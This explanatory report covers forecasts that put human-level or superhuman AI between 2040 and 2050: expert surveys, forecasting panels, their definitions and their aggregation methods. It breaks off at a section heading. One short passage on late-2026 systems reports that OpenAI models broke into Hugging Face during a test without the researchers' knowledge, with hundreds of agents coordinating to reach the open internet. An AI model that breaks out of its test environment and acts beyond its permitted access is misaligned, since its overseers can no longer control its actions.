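# Forecasts that place human-level or superhuman AI between 2040 and 2050

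## What is being forecast, and who names the 2040s

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence are estimates of when machines will be able to do most or all of the work that people do. AI researchers, economists and specialist forecasters produce them by polling experts, pooling the judgements of people with good forecasting records, or projecting trends such as the growth of computing power. Several of the best-known forecasts give a 50% chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2050. The leaders of AI companies expect it far sooner. In January 2025 they were speaking of two to five years, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours.

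Some of that gap comes from real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, and some from people forecasting different events under similar names or readers taking a single year from a forecast that spreads its probability over many decades.

### The thresholds

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that matches people across most cognitive work, but each forecaster defines it differently. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) define it as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a blogger's summary of his own views, defines it as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

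The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a stricter definition of AGI, used by the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. In every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

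Surveys of AI researchers mostly use another term, high-level (sometimes human-level) machine intelligence, or HLMI, but they define it differently. In an early poll in 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as machines that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, asked about machines collectively doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The largest series of surveys, run by the research group AI Impacts since 2016, uses the most demanding definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), part of that series, told respondents that HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

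HLMI is already a superhuman standard, because no person can do every task better than the people who do it for a living. A machine would not qualify if it only matched the typical specialist in every field, or if people were still better at even one task. Physical work counts too (the same survey's list of tasks includes wiring a new house), and the machine has to be cheaper than human workers. Grace and colleagues exempt only aspects of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted as a juror. So a company could correctly announce AGI in 2028, using a reasonable but weaker definition, even if HLMI did not arrive until 2047.

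A second question in the AI Impacts surveys is when full automation of labour (FAOL) will be feasible, meaning that machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Because occupations consist of tasks, this definition is close to that of HLMI, yet the median forecast for FAOL in the 2023 survey was 2116, nearly 70 years after the median for HLMI.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of how it performs on a given test. Ajeya Cotra, who built an influential forecasting model for the funder Open Philanthropy, pointed out that HLMI is a stronger condition, because machines that merely complement human workers could be transformative. Hadshar quotes her on this in an overview of forecasts written with the Forecasting Research Institute.

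Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best human experts in nearly all intellectual fields. It overlaps with HLMI, which requires machines to be better than humans by any margin, but also to do physical work and cost less. A superintelligence might not qualify as HLMI because it was too expensive or couldn't do physical work.

### Capability, deployment and social change

After fixing a threshold, a forecaster still has to choose which event to put a date on. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three events. The first is when some system has the capability, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when the capability is part of widely used products or workflows. The third is social transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become measurable at scale.

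The gaps between these moments can be long. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after the first adoption. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, so Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old lags will hold. Very capable AI might also speed its own adoption. They give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. The two can both be right, because the computer scientist is predicting when a capability will arrive and the economist is predicting when its consequences will.

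The same person can count as an early forecaster or a 2040s forecaster, depending on whether the quoted date is for AI's capability or its use. The blogger at Astral Codex Ten gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. He also gives even odds that the "diffusion gap", the time from then until AI actually does half of those jobs, will last less than ten years. Adding the two midpoints gives a date of about 2044, which is rough because medians do not strictly add.

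The forecasts with medians in the 2040s refer to different stages. The AI Impacts questions are about capability only. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labour as also requiring deployment, but the survey's instruction for both questions was to "think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues raise the possibility that some respondents considered adoption anyway. LEAP's definition refers to a slightly later stage, because the system has to be on sale at a tolerable price. It also requires more than half of the panelists to agree that AGI exists, which could happen some years after the technology arrives. Transformative AI belongs by definition to the last stage, but Cotra's model estimates when the computing power to train such a system becomes attainable, which is earlier.

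### A date is one point on a curve

A forecast of this kind is a probability distribution over years. Analysts usually draw it as a cumulative curve, which shows the chance that the event will have happened by each year. The median date is the year at which the curve crosses 50%, and the quartiles are the years at which it crosses 25% and 75%.

In LEAP's survey of April and May 2026, experts gave AGI, if it comes before 2100, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Half of the probability lies outside the 26 years from 2039 to 2065. Only about a quarter falls between 2039 and 2050, so the group thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive in the 2040s even though its median is 2050. The
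forecast is also skewed towards later dates, with eleven years between the lower quartile and the median and fifteen between the median and the upper quartile. Most such forecasts are skewed this way, because an event that has not yet happened cannot come earlier than the present but can come very late.

A median in the mid-2040s still leaves a real chance that the AI arrives much earlier. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. 80,000 Hours reads their curve as passing 25% in about 2032. The tail is even longer on the late side. Experts in a 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median of 2046 for one version of advanced AI, with a 90% interval from 2029 to 2097.

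The "median" of a group's forecasts can mean two things. The AI Impacts team fits a curve to each respondent's answers, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. LEAP's organisers report the middle answer among their experts. The two procedures can give different dates for the same set of answers, and Adamczewski (2024) stresses in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that turning survey replies into a single curve takes many judgements. These are reasons not to read much into a difference of two or three years. Katja Grace, who has led all four AI Impacts surveys, defends the survey's methods in *FAQ* but recommends treating the results as rough estimates.

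### Forecasts with an "if" attached

Many of these dates hold only under a condition, and the condition tends to drop out when people quote them.

For HLMI, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", which excludes events such as a great war or a collapse of research funding. Anyone who thinks such events likely would have reason to expect a date later than 2047. The wording does not settle whether a deliberate slowdown would count as a disruption. This ambiguity now matters in practice. In September 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told staff that he was open to slowing the company's pace, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, publicly called for slower development, according to Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article. The question about full automation of labour did not include the no-disruption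 assumption, so the two AI Impacts dates are forecasts under somewhat different assumptions.

LEAP's condition does more to the number. Its quartiles assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. To remove the condition, multiply each probability by 0.8:

- 25% by 2039 becomes 20%.
- 50% by 2050 becomes 40%.
- 75% by 2065 becomes 60%.

The unconditional forecast reaches 50% when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.8 × 62.5% = 50%). A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 reaches 62.5% in about 2057. This date is approximate, because the calculation multiplies the medians of two separate questions, and the result need not match any one expert's view. But it shows that LEAP's 50% date of 2050 falls within the 2040–2050 window partly because the forecast is conditional.

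### Two measures of AI progress

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP, used to train a model. Cotra based her forecasts on estimates of how much training compute a transformative system would need and when developers would be able to use that much.

An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled human. The best-known measurements come from METR, a research group that tests AI systems on software tasks of known length.

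### Forecasts with a median between 2040 and 2050

The forecasters in the table include survey respondents, panels and one individual modeller. Müller and Bostrom received replies from 170 people, only 29 of whom were among the 100 most cited authors in AI, according to *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). The table takes their median from a vendor's summary, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) brought together experts and superforecasters, who had scored well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Samotsvety is a group of especially successful forecasters. Hadshar lists its forecast as 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050, and a straight line between those points crosses 50% in about 2042.

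According to a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts took its latest survey in December 2024, published it in September 2026, and included 1,580 respondents in the analysis. Two of the rows mention an adversarial Turing test, in which questioners try hard to tell the machine from a person through conversation.

| Forecaster | Made | Event forecast | Median date | Reported by |
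|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom's survey | 2012–13 | HLMI: most professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 | OwnYourAI |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | about 2050 | Hadshar; Sarma and colleagues |
| Cotra, revised | 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 | Hadshar |
| XPT experts | 2022 | One system that passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three further tests | 2046 | Hadshar |
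| Samotsvety | January 2023 | AI that passes an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts | about 2042 (interpolated) | Hadshar |
| AI Impacts survey | autumn 2023 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply, if science continues undisrupted | 2047 | Grace and colleagues |
| AI Impacts survey | December 2024 | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 | Portfolio |
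| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2050 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI in non-physical work, if before 2100 | 2047 | Forecasting Research Institute |

### AI systems in late 2026

All but the last two of these forecasts predate the current generation of AI. In May 2026 METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3 hours and 6 minutes. Less than three weeks earlier, the best result had been an hour and a half. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Investigators found that hundreds of AI agents had coordinated to reach the open internet. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September, its president,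 Greg Brockman, hinted that the AGI era might be starting, according to Insider.gr. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes a small Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in early October, in which 22.3% said that AGI already exists and 52.4% thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough.

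## Surveys of AI researchers: how thousands of answers become one date

### The poll behind "2040–2050"

The best-known source of the range "2040 to 2050" is a questionnaire that received 170 replies. Müller and Bostrom sent it to four groups in 2012 and 2013 (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most people there were theorists, and many distrusted claims of easy progress. Another group had attended two conferences on artificial general intelligence in Oxford and thought the field should go back to building general intelligence directly. The other two were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence and the 100 most cited authors in AI.

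The questionnaire used the newly coined term "high-level machine intelligence" because terms like "artificial general intelligence" might have tied it to one camp. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then picked a year between 2012 and 5000 by which there would be a 10% chance of such intelligence existing, and did the same for 50% and 90%, or ticked "never". They also answered a question about superintelligence, described as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions.

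| Group | Asked | Replied | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% | 90% | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory conference | 88 | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 250 | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
| Most cited authors | 100 | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
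| All | 549 | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

All dates and chances in the table are medians. The overall date of 2040 depends heavily on attendees of the AGI conferences, who gave 72 of the 170 replies. The medians of the other three groups range from 2048 to 2050, so without the AGI attendees the overall median would also fall in that range. The most cited authors are the closest of the four groups to a neutral panel of experts, but only 29 of them replied. The first two groups came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and the two link the higher response rates in those groups to this personal connection.

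The range "2040 to 2050" matches the spread of the four group medians. The experts' own range for the arrival of HLMI was far wider, from a 10% chance by 2022 to a 90% chance by 2075, though people sometimes read "2040 to 2050" as the period in which they expected it. The averages exclude anyone who ticked "never", which seven respondents did for the 50% question and 28 did for the 90% question. If those 28 counted as later than any year on the list, the 2075 date would be later.

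The median respondent gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow HLMI within two years and a 75% chance that it would do so within 30. The AGI group was again the outlier, at 90% for 30 years, compared with 50% among the most cited authors. The later AI Impacts surveys included a similar question about AI vastly better than humans across all professions. In 2022 and 2023, the median answers were 10% within two years and 60% within 30, according to Grace and colleagues.

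The results of earlier polls, which date back to one by the AI researcher Donald Michie in 1972, depended heavily on who was asked. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 100 of 123 participants said that machines able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence were more than 50 years away or would never come. At an AGI conference three years later, 21 respondents gave 2045 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of doing Nobel Prize-level research. The difference between the two questions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Müller and Bostrom list both polls and fairly describe earlier efforts as small samples of particular groups.

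### From three answers to one curve

The AI Impacts surveys replaced conference lists with a rule that the organisers write to everyone they can reach who published in the previous year at a leading venue for AI research. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023 they have also included three other conferences and a journal. The invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress. The organisers offer payment, typically $50, and send several reminders. Before the survey goes out, test respondents work through it while saying aloud what they think each question means. Grace estimates that the survey takes about 15 minutes, so respondents can spend only a few minutes on the date of human-level AI.

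The software randomly assigns each respondent one of two formats for all timing questions. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years it will take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the chance that it will have arrived within 10, 20 and 40 years. In both formats, each respondent gives three points, each pairing a year with a probability.

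To turn each respondent's three points into a full forecast, the analysts fit a gamma distribution, a type of curve often used for waiting times. The curve starts at zero, and its shape and scale can be adjusted. For each respondent, the analysts choose the shape and scale that minimize the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the respondent's. The median answers in the 2023 fixed-probabilities group were 5, 20 and 50 years. The exponential, the simplest gamma curve, comes close to those three points. With a median of 20 years, it gives a probability of 16% after 5 years and 82% after 50.

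For each future year, the analysts then average the probabilities from all the individual curves. The averages form a new curve, and the year in which it crosses 50% is the published date. In 2023 this procedure produced the date 2047 from 1,714 sets of answers about HLMI.

To see what the averaging does, suppose two respondents have exponential curves, one with a median of 10 years and the other with a median of 60. The chance that HLMI has arrived within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/10) on the first curve and 1 − 2^(−t/60) on the second. After 22 years, these chances are 78% and 22%, which average to 50%. The combined median is therefore about 22 years, although the mean of the two individual medians is 35.

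The combined median is far more sensitive to the early forecaster than to the late one. If the first person's median drops from 10 years to 5, the combined median falls from 22 years to 14. If the second person's median drops from 60 years to 55, the combined median falls by less than one year. Even if the second person's median rose to 600 years, the combined median would rise only to about 44.

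A few respondents enter enormous numbers, which distort any average of the years themselves. In 2023 the mean answer to the 50% question about full automation of labour was 784,000 years. Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 data, tried several other ways of combining the answers. Some forecasters recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme views. If one person says 1% and another says 10%, this method gives 3.2%, while the ordinary average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the result drops to 1.0%, while the ordinary average only falls to 5.05%. But the method doesn't work on the survey's data, because too many of the fitted curves are at practically 0% or 100% in any given year.

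By his informal comparison, averaging the probabilities effectively ignores how far anyone goes below 10% or above 90%, which is odd for a survey that explicitly asks people for their 10% and 90% dates. He settles instead on taking the median respondent's probability for each year. For HLMI, this gives nearly the same 50% date, so the 2047 result depends little on the averaging.

In the early years of the curve, the average sits above the median respondent because a minority with very short forecasts pulls it up. The much-quoted 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 comes from that average. The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group put the 10% mark in 2028, five years ahead, while the median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 10% chance by 2033, ten years ahead.

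The gamma curve is a weaker choice than the averaging, but it matters less. With two adjustable numbers, it can match two of a person's points exactly, but usually not all three. Adamczewski found very poor fits for more than 15% of the answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma with curves that pass through every point, the combined result hardly changed.

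### The four surveys

| Survey taken | Responses analysed | HLMI, 50% chance | FAOL, 50% chance | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The figures for the first three surveys come from Grace and colleagues, apart from the 2016 sample size, which AI Impacts lists on its site. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) first gave the 2022 date as 2059, and some pages still do. Small changes to the code and data cleaning later moved it to 2060. Each sample size is the total for the survey, and fewer people answer any one question. In 2023, 1,714 people answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour (FAOL).

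The HLMI date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in about fifteen months, during which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. The researchers' opinion did change over those months. The survey had grown from two venues to six, which could have brought in people with different views, but Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among respondents from the old and new venues. They also tested the change among respondents given the fixed-probabilities format, and chance alone would very rarely produce a shift that large (p = 0.0001).

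It is hard to judge whether the forecast changed in proportion to the evidence. For the 32 individual tasks in both surveys, the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, but respondents already expected most of those tasks within a decade, which left less room for a large shift. Still, a thirteen-year revision in little more than a year suggests that the previous forecast of 2060 had little evidence behind it.

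For the latest survey, the organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%. They removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. These numbers and the new dates come from Portfolio's news report. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, which seems to conflict with the 2,778 respondents of the year before. The forecast time until HLMI had fallen from 45 years in the 2016 survey to 18.

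Surveying more researchers gives a more precise estimate of their average opinion, but it does not make the date more certain. The published charts show a narrow band around the 2023 curve, and Grace and colleagues warn that it is narrow because there were many respondents, not because their views converged. Individual forecasts still differ widely. In the fixed-probabilities group, 15% of respondents expected the chance of HLMI to reach 50% in seven years or less, and 15% expected that to take fifty years or more. Many respondents do not seem to realise how much they disagree. When the organisers asked 671 of them how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from those of the typical AI researcher, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot".

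### Asking for a year or for a probability

People asked how likely something is by a set year consistently forecast later dates than people asked in what year it will reach a set probability. In 2023, the fixed-years group put a 50% chance of HLMI 34 years away, while the fixed-probabilities group put it 17 years away. The software assigned people to the two groups at random, so differences in opinion cannot explain the twofold gap. The same respondents would presumably have given much earlier or later dates in the other format.

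The effect appears for single occupations too. In Adamczewski's example, half of the people asked about 2043 gave at least a 50% chance that machines could fully replace retail salespeople by then. Among those asked instead for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know which format is more accurate, and they give the two equal weight. In the 2023 survey, the fixed-probabilities format alone would have given a date of 2040, and the other format alone would have given 2057. The published figure, 24 years, is a compromise between the two. As a rough check, an equal average of two exponential curves with medians of 17 and 34 years crosses 50% after 23.6 years.

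The survey's result for HLMI is 2047. A quoted date of 2040 describes only the respondents who gave years for set probabilities, or comes from Müller and Bostrom's poll a decade earlier.

The trend towards earlier dates is more reliable than the dates themselves. Even the later of the two answers in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 combined forecast of 37 years. The organisers repeat nearly identical questions in both formats each time, so a bias from the wording should affect all of the surveys about equally and would not explain the trend.

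Third, the organisers asked respondents what fraction of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. If progress is steady, the median projection reaches human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years for HLMI, but it relies on the same people's judgement of how much distance is left. HLMI also requires much more than human-level performance in one area.

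### Asking about tasks or occupations

The gap between HLMI and full automation of labour is the most serious problem for the date in the 2040s. Since jobs consist of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI, but in every survey respondents have put it at least 56 years later.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason for the gap, but they offer several candidates. One is the no-disruption assumption, which applies only to HLMI, but the gap is probably too large for this to be the main cause. In Adamczewski's rerun of the original method, the HLMI curve has passed 50% by 2051, when the curve for full automation is at 20%. For disruption alone to explain this difference, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance that a disruption by mid-century would block the technology (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). Nothing in the survey suggests that they consider disruption that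 likely.

The order of the questions is a more plausible cause. Before they come to full automation, respondents estimate when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also have to think of an occupation that will be among the last to go, and to date that. Someone who has just picked the hardest job imaginable and given it a late date can hardly give an earlier one for all jobs. The HLMI question has no such warm-up. (The jobs that respondents named most often were in computing and mathematics, their own line of work.)

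Respondents may also have misread the two questions. Besides confusing feasibility with adoption, some may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Their answers about tasks would then be too early for HLMI, which is defined to include physical work.

A comparison with another survey suggests that respondents do not read the definitions very closely. *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, used a much lower threshold, just over 90% of economically relevant tasks, and its 50% date was 2060. The AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022, which required every task, gave 2061 and 2060. Lowering the threshold made almost no difference to the date, while replacing "task" with "occupation" added 75 years or more. Subtracting a few years from 2047 is therefore not a reliable way to estimate what researchers expect for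 an intermediate threshold, such as AI that can do most office work.

Adamczewski treats the two questions as wordings of the same question and merges the answers with equal weight. The median for the merged data is 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He also made other changes to the method, but on their own these barely moved the median years, so almost all of the shift from 2047 to 2073 comes from including the answers about full automation.

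He argues for merging partly because of how people use the results. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, had already conceded part of this point in 2022, when it remarked that leaving the questions about full automation out of the headline figure biased it.

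The merged date has weaknesses. Equal weighting is a convention, and Adamczewski has only moderate confidence that merging is an improvement. If the warm-up questions distort the answers about occupations, merging carries that distortion into the combined date. Respondents are also divided about full automation. One large cluster puts its chances by 2080 and by 2100 near zero and another puts them near 100%, so a date in the middle reflects the views of few of them. These weaknesses are reasons not to treat 2073 as a better estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. The date does show that a seemingly minor choice in the wording of one question can move the result by a quarter of a century.

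The 2016 survey shows the same instability in a simpler form. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the median answers about full automation as 50 years for a 10% chance, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%. These look like the round numbers people choose when they have no way to reach a more exact one.

### Who answers and who does not

Only 15% of the researchers invited in 2023 responded, and 10% in 2024. If those who take part differ from those who don't, the average opinion in the survey will differ from the average in the field. Sarma and colleagues mention that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can do. A reader who commented on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suggested that researchers unconcerned about the dangers of AI may not have opened the survey.

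Grace answers that the response rate is normal for a survey of this kind. In one analysis of 199 surveys, the median rate was 26%, but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. A comparable survey of AI researchers in 2025 had a response rate of 4%. She also points out that a vague invitation gives people little basis for deciding whether to take part according to their opinions. About 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, and 95% of those who answer at least one reach the end.

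Most of her defence concerns the survey's results on human extinction and only partly applies to the dates. A normal response rate can still produce a biased sample. Comparing respondents with people who did not respond gives better evidence. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and those who did expected HLMI eleven years earlier than other respondents. Correcting for this would make the date slightly earlier. People with a professional interest in AI risk may be overrepresented, but only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had been a particular interest of theirs. There could still be a bias that the organisers could not measure, for example if busier researchers hold different views.

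According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey think it probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. These researchers are also the most likely to have seen unreleased systems, and their companies' leaders give far earlier dates.

A generous assumption gives a rough upper limit on the effect of the missing staff. Suppose they should have made up a further tenth of the 2023 sample, and all of them were certain of HLMI by 2035. The average curve would then reach 50% when the other respondents reached 44.4% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.444 = 0.5). The HLMI curve passed 20% in 2031 and 50% in 2047, and a straight line between those points reaches 44.4% in about 2044. Adding the missing staff would have moved the published date about three years earlier, much less than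 the effect of either change in wording. A survey that counts every respondent equally cannot show whether the missing staff's views deserve more weight than their share of the sample.

Grace concedes that experts' predictions change with the wording of the question and vary so much that most of them must be far wrong. She and her co-authors also say that the respondents are experts in AI research who may not be skilled at forecasting. She argues that they are still worth asking because policy always rests on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are better than decision-makers' unstated assumptions. This is a reasonable defence of running the survey, but it gives much less support to treating 2047 or 2042 as a finding about when human-level AI will arrive.

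The most recent date also comes from data that were more than 18 months old when the results came out, as Portfolio notes. That delay matters because researchers had moved their date thirteen years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023. No one knows what date they would give after seeing the systems of 2025 and 2026, although all three revisions so far have been towards earlier dates.

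The Cybernews poll of October 2026 is more recent but much less informative. Even if its 103 respondents had been a random sample, the sampling error would be about ±8 percentage points for the share who said AGI already exists, and about ±10 points for the share who thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough.

Its respondents may also differ from those of AI Impacts. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in what appears to be the same poll wanted to slow or stop developing frontier AI. In December 2024, when AI Impacts asked which pace of development over the next five years would make people most optimistic, 34% chose a slower one and 34% a faster one. Opinion may have shifted after a year of incidents and warnings, or the later poll may have reached an unusually worried group.

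## Forecasting panels and platforms

Each AI Impacts survey draws a fresh sample of researchers, most of whom spend only a few minutes on the date of human-level AI. Members of a standing panel answer questions for months or years, write down their reasons and are scored once the outcomes are known. Forecasting platforms do something similar with volunteers. If the dates in the 2040s came mainly from hurried answers by people with no practice at forecasting, panel members and platform users should give different dates. Users of Metaculus, the best-known platform, did, with a median of 2033 in February 2026. But a few months later the experts on the LEAP panel gave 2050, and its superforecasters gave 2047.

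### How a standing panel works

The Forecasting Research Institute has run LEAP since the summer of 2025, with a new wave of questions roughly every month. Its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 participating experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at policy think tanks. Fifty-eight superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public answered the same questions. Computer scientists made up less than a quarter of the experts, so the expert group is very different from the AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts. Many of LEAP's experts may know less than those researchers about how AI systems work and more about how technologies spread through an economy.

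Superforecasters serve as a check on the experts because they have good forecasting records on other subjects and less reason to be enthusiastic about AI. When the two groups agree, it is harder to attribute their forecast to the experts' attachment to their own field.

LEAP has also asked the same people the same question twice, which shows whether they changed their minds without the effect of a changing sample. In its first wave, and again in wave 8 in April and May 2026, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, which places electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Of these respondents, 74% stayed within one point of their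 earlier answer, 15% went up by more than one point and 11% went down by more than one point.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which covers wave 4, panelists with similar forecasts gave incompatible written reasons for them. Some saw the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to let companies raise their revenues sharply without hiring.

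According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), one of the LEAP panel's founding principles is to track whose predictions turn out best. He also describes LEAP as an attempt to replace vague claims about AGI with testable questions, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips. When the organisers asked about AGI in wave 8, they needed a way to make that question testable too.

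### What LEAP asks about AGI

AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it exists. Each panelist gave the probability that this would happen before 2100 and the year they would expect it if it did.

LEAP's definition of AGI is demanding because the system has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. A system that met this standard in law, programming and accounting would still fail if it fell short in one other desk job. The other terms are more lenient. The system can be worse than people at a tenth of the tasks in each job and can cost several times as much. The human standard is also fixed at 2025 performance, so it does not rise if professionals improve by working with AI. A footnote to the institute's summary instead gives the threshold as beating "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical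 work tasks". Beating the best person is harder than beating nine professionals in ten, so anyone who had the footnote's version in mind would probably give a later date.

Deciding by vote gives the question a clear answer, but panelists then have to forecast each other's opinions as well as the technology. A panelist who expects the technology in 2045, followed by five years of argument about whether it qualifies, should answer 2050.

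Similar wording caused trouble in an earlier LEAP question, which described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each description as the best match. The Forecasting Research Institute at first reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios. A commenter on its post *Introducing LEAP* objected that they might not be probabilities. A panelist who was certain of moderate progress, but expected a third of the panel to judge it differently, should have answered 67% for moderate progress, which looks like doubt about the outcome. The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, argued that many respondents had probably misread the long question. The LEAP team corrected its wording but maintained that the problem did not affect the main findings.

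The AGI question avoids this confusion because panelists estimate the probability of a majority, not its size. Their answers still don't show how much time they allowed for the others to be persuaded. titotal recommended asking directly about AI progress as well as using questions that the organisers can score. For AGI, the difference between the two answers would show how long a delay panelists assumed.

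The years people quote as the panel's forecasts, 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, are medians that assume a majority will recognise AGI before 2100. Both groups gave that assumption an 80% chance, so each group's unconditional chance of recognition by its median year is 40%, not 50%.

The experts' quartiles, 2039 and 2065, describe a typical expert's uncertainty. The panel as a whole is less certain, because experts also disagree with each other. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across LEAP's first questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If the same split holds for AGI, the panel's combined spread would be about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) a typical expert's, and the middle half of its probability would cover about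 37 years instead of 26.

LEAP's definition of AGI requires commercial availability, so a government that kept a capable enough system off the market would also delay the AGI date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert in wave 9 gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and a 75% chance by 2034. Wave 9 did not update the AGI date, and wave 10 was about the benefits of AI.

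### Why the panel's date is so late

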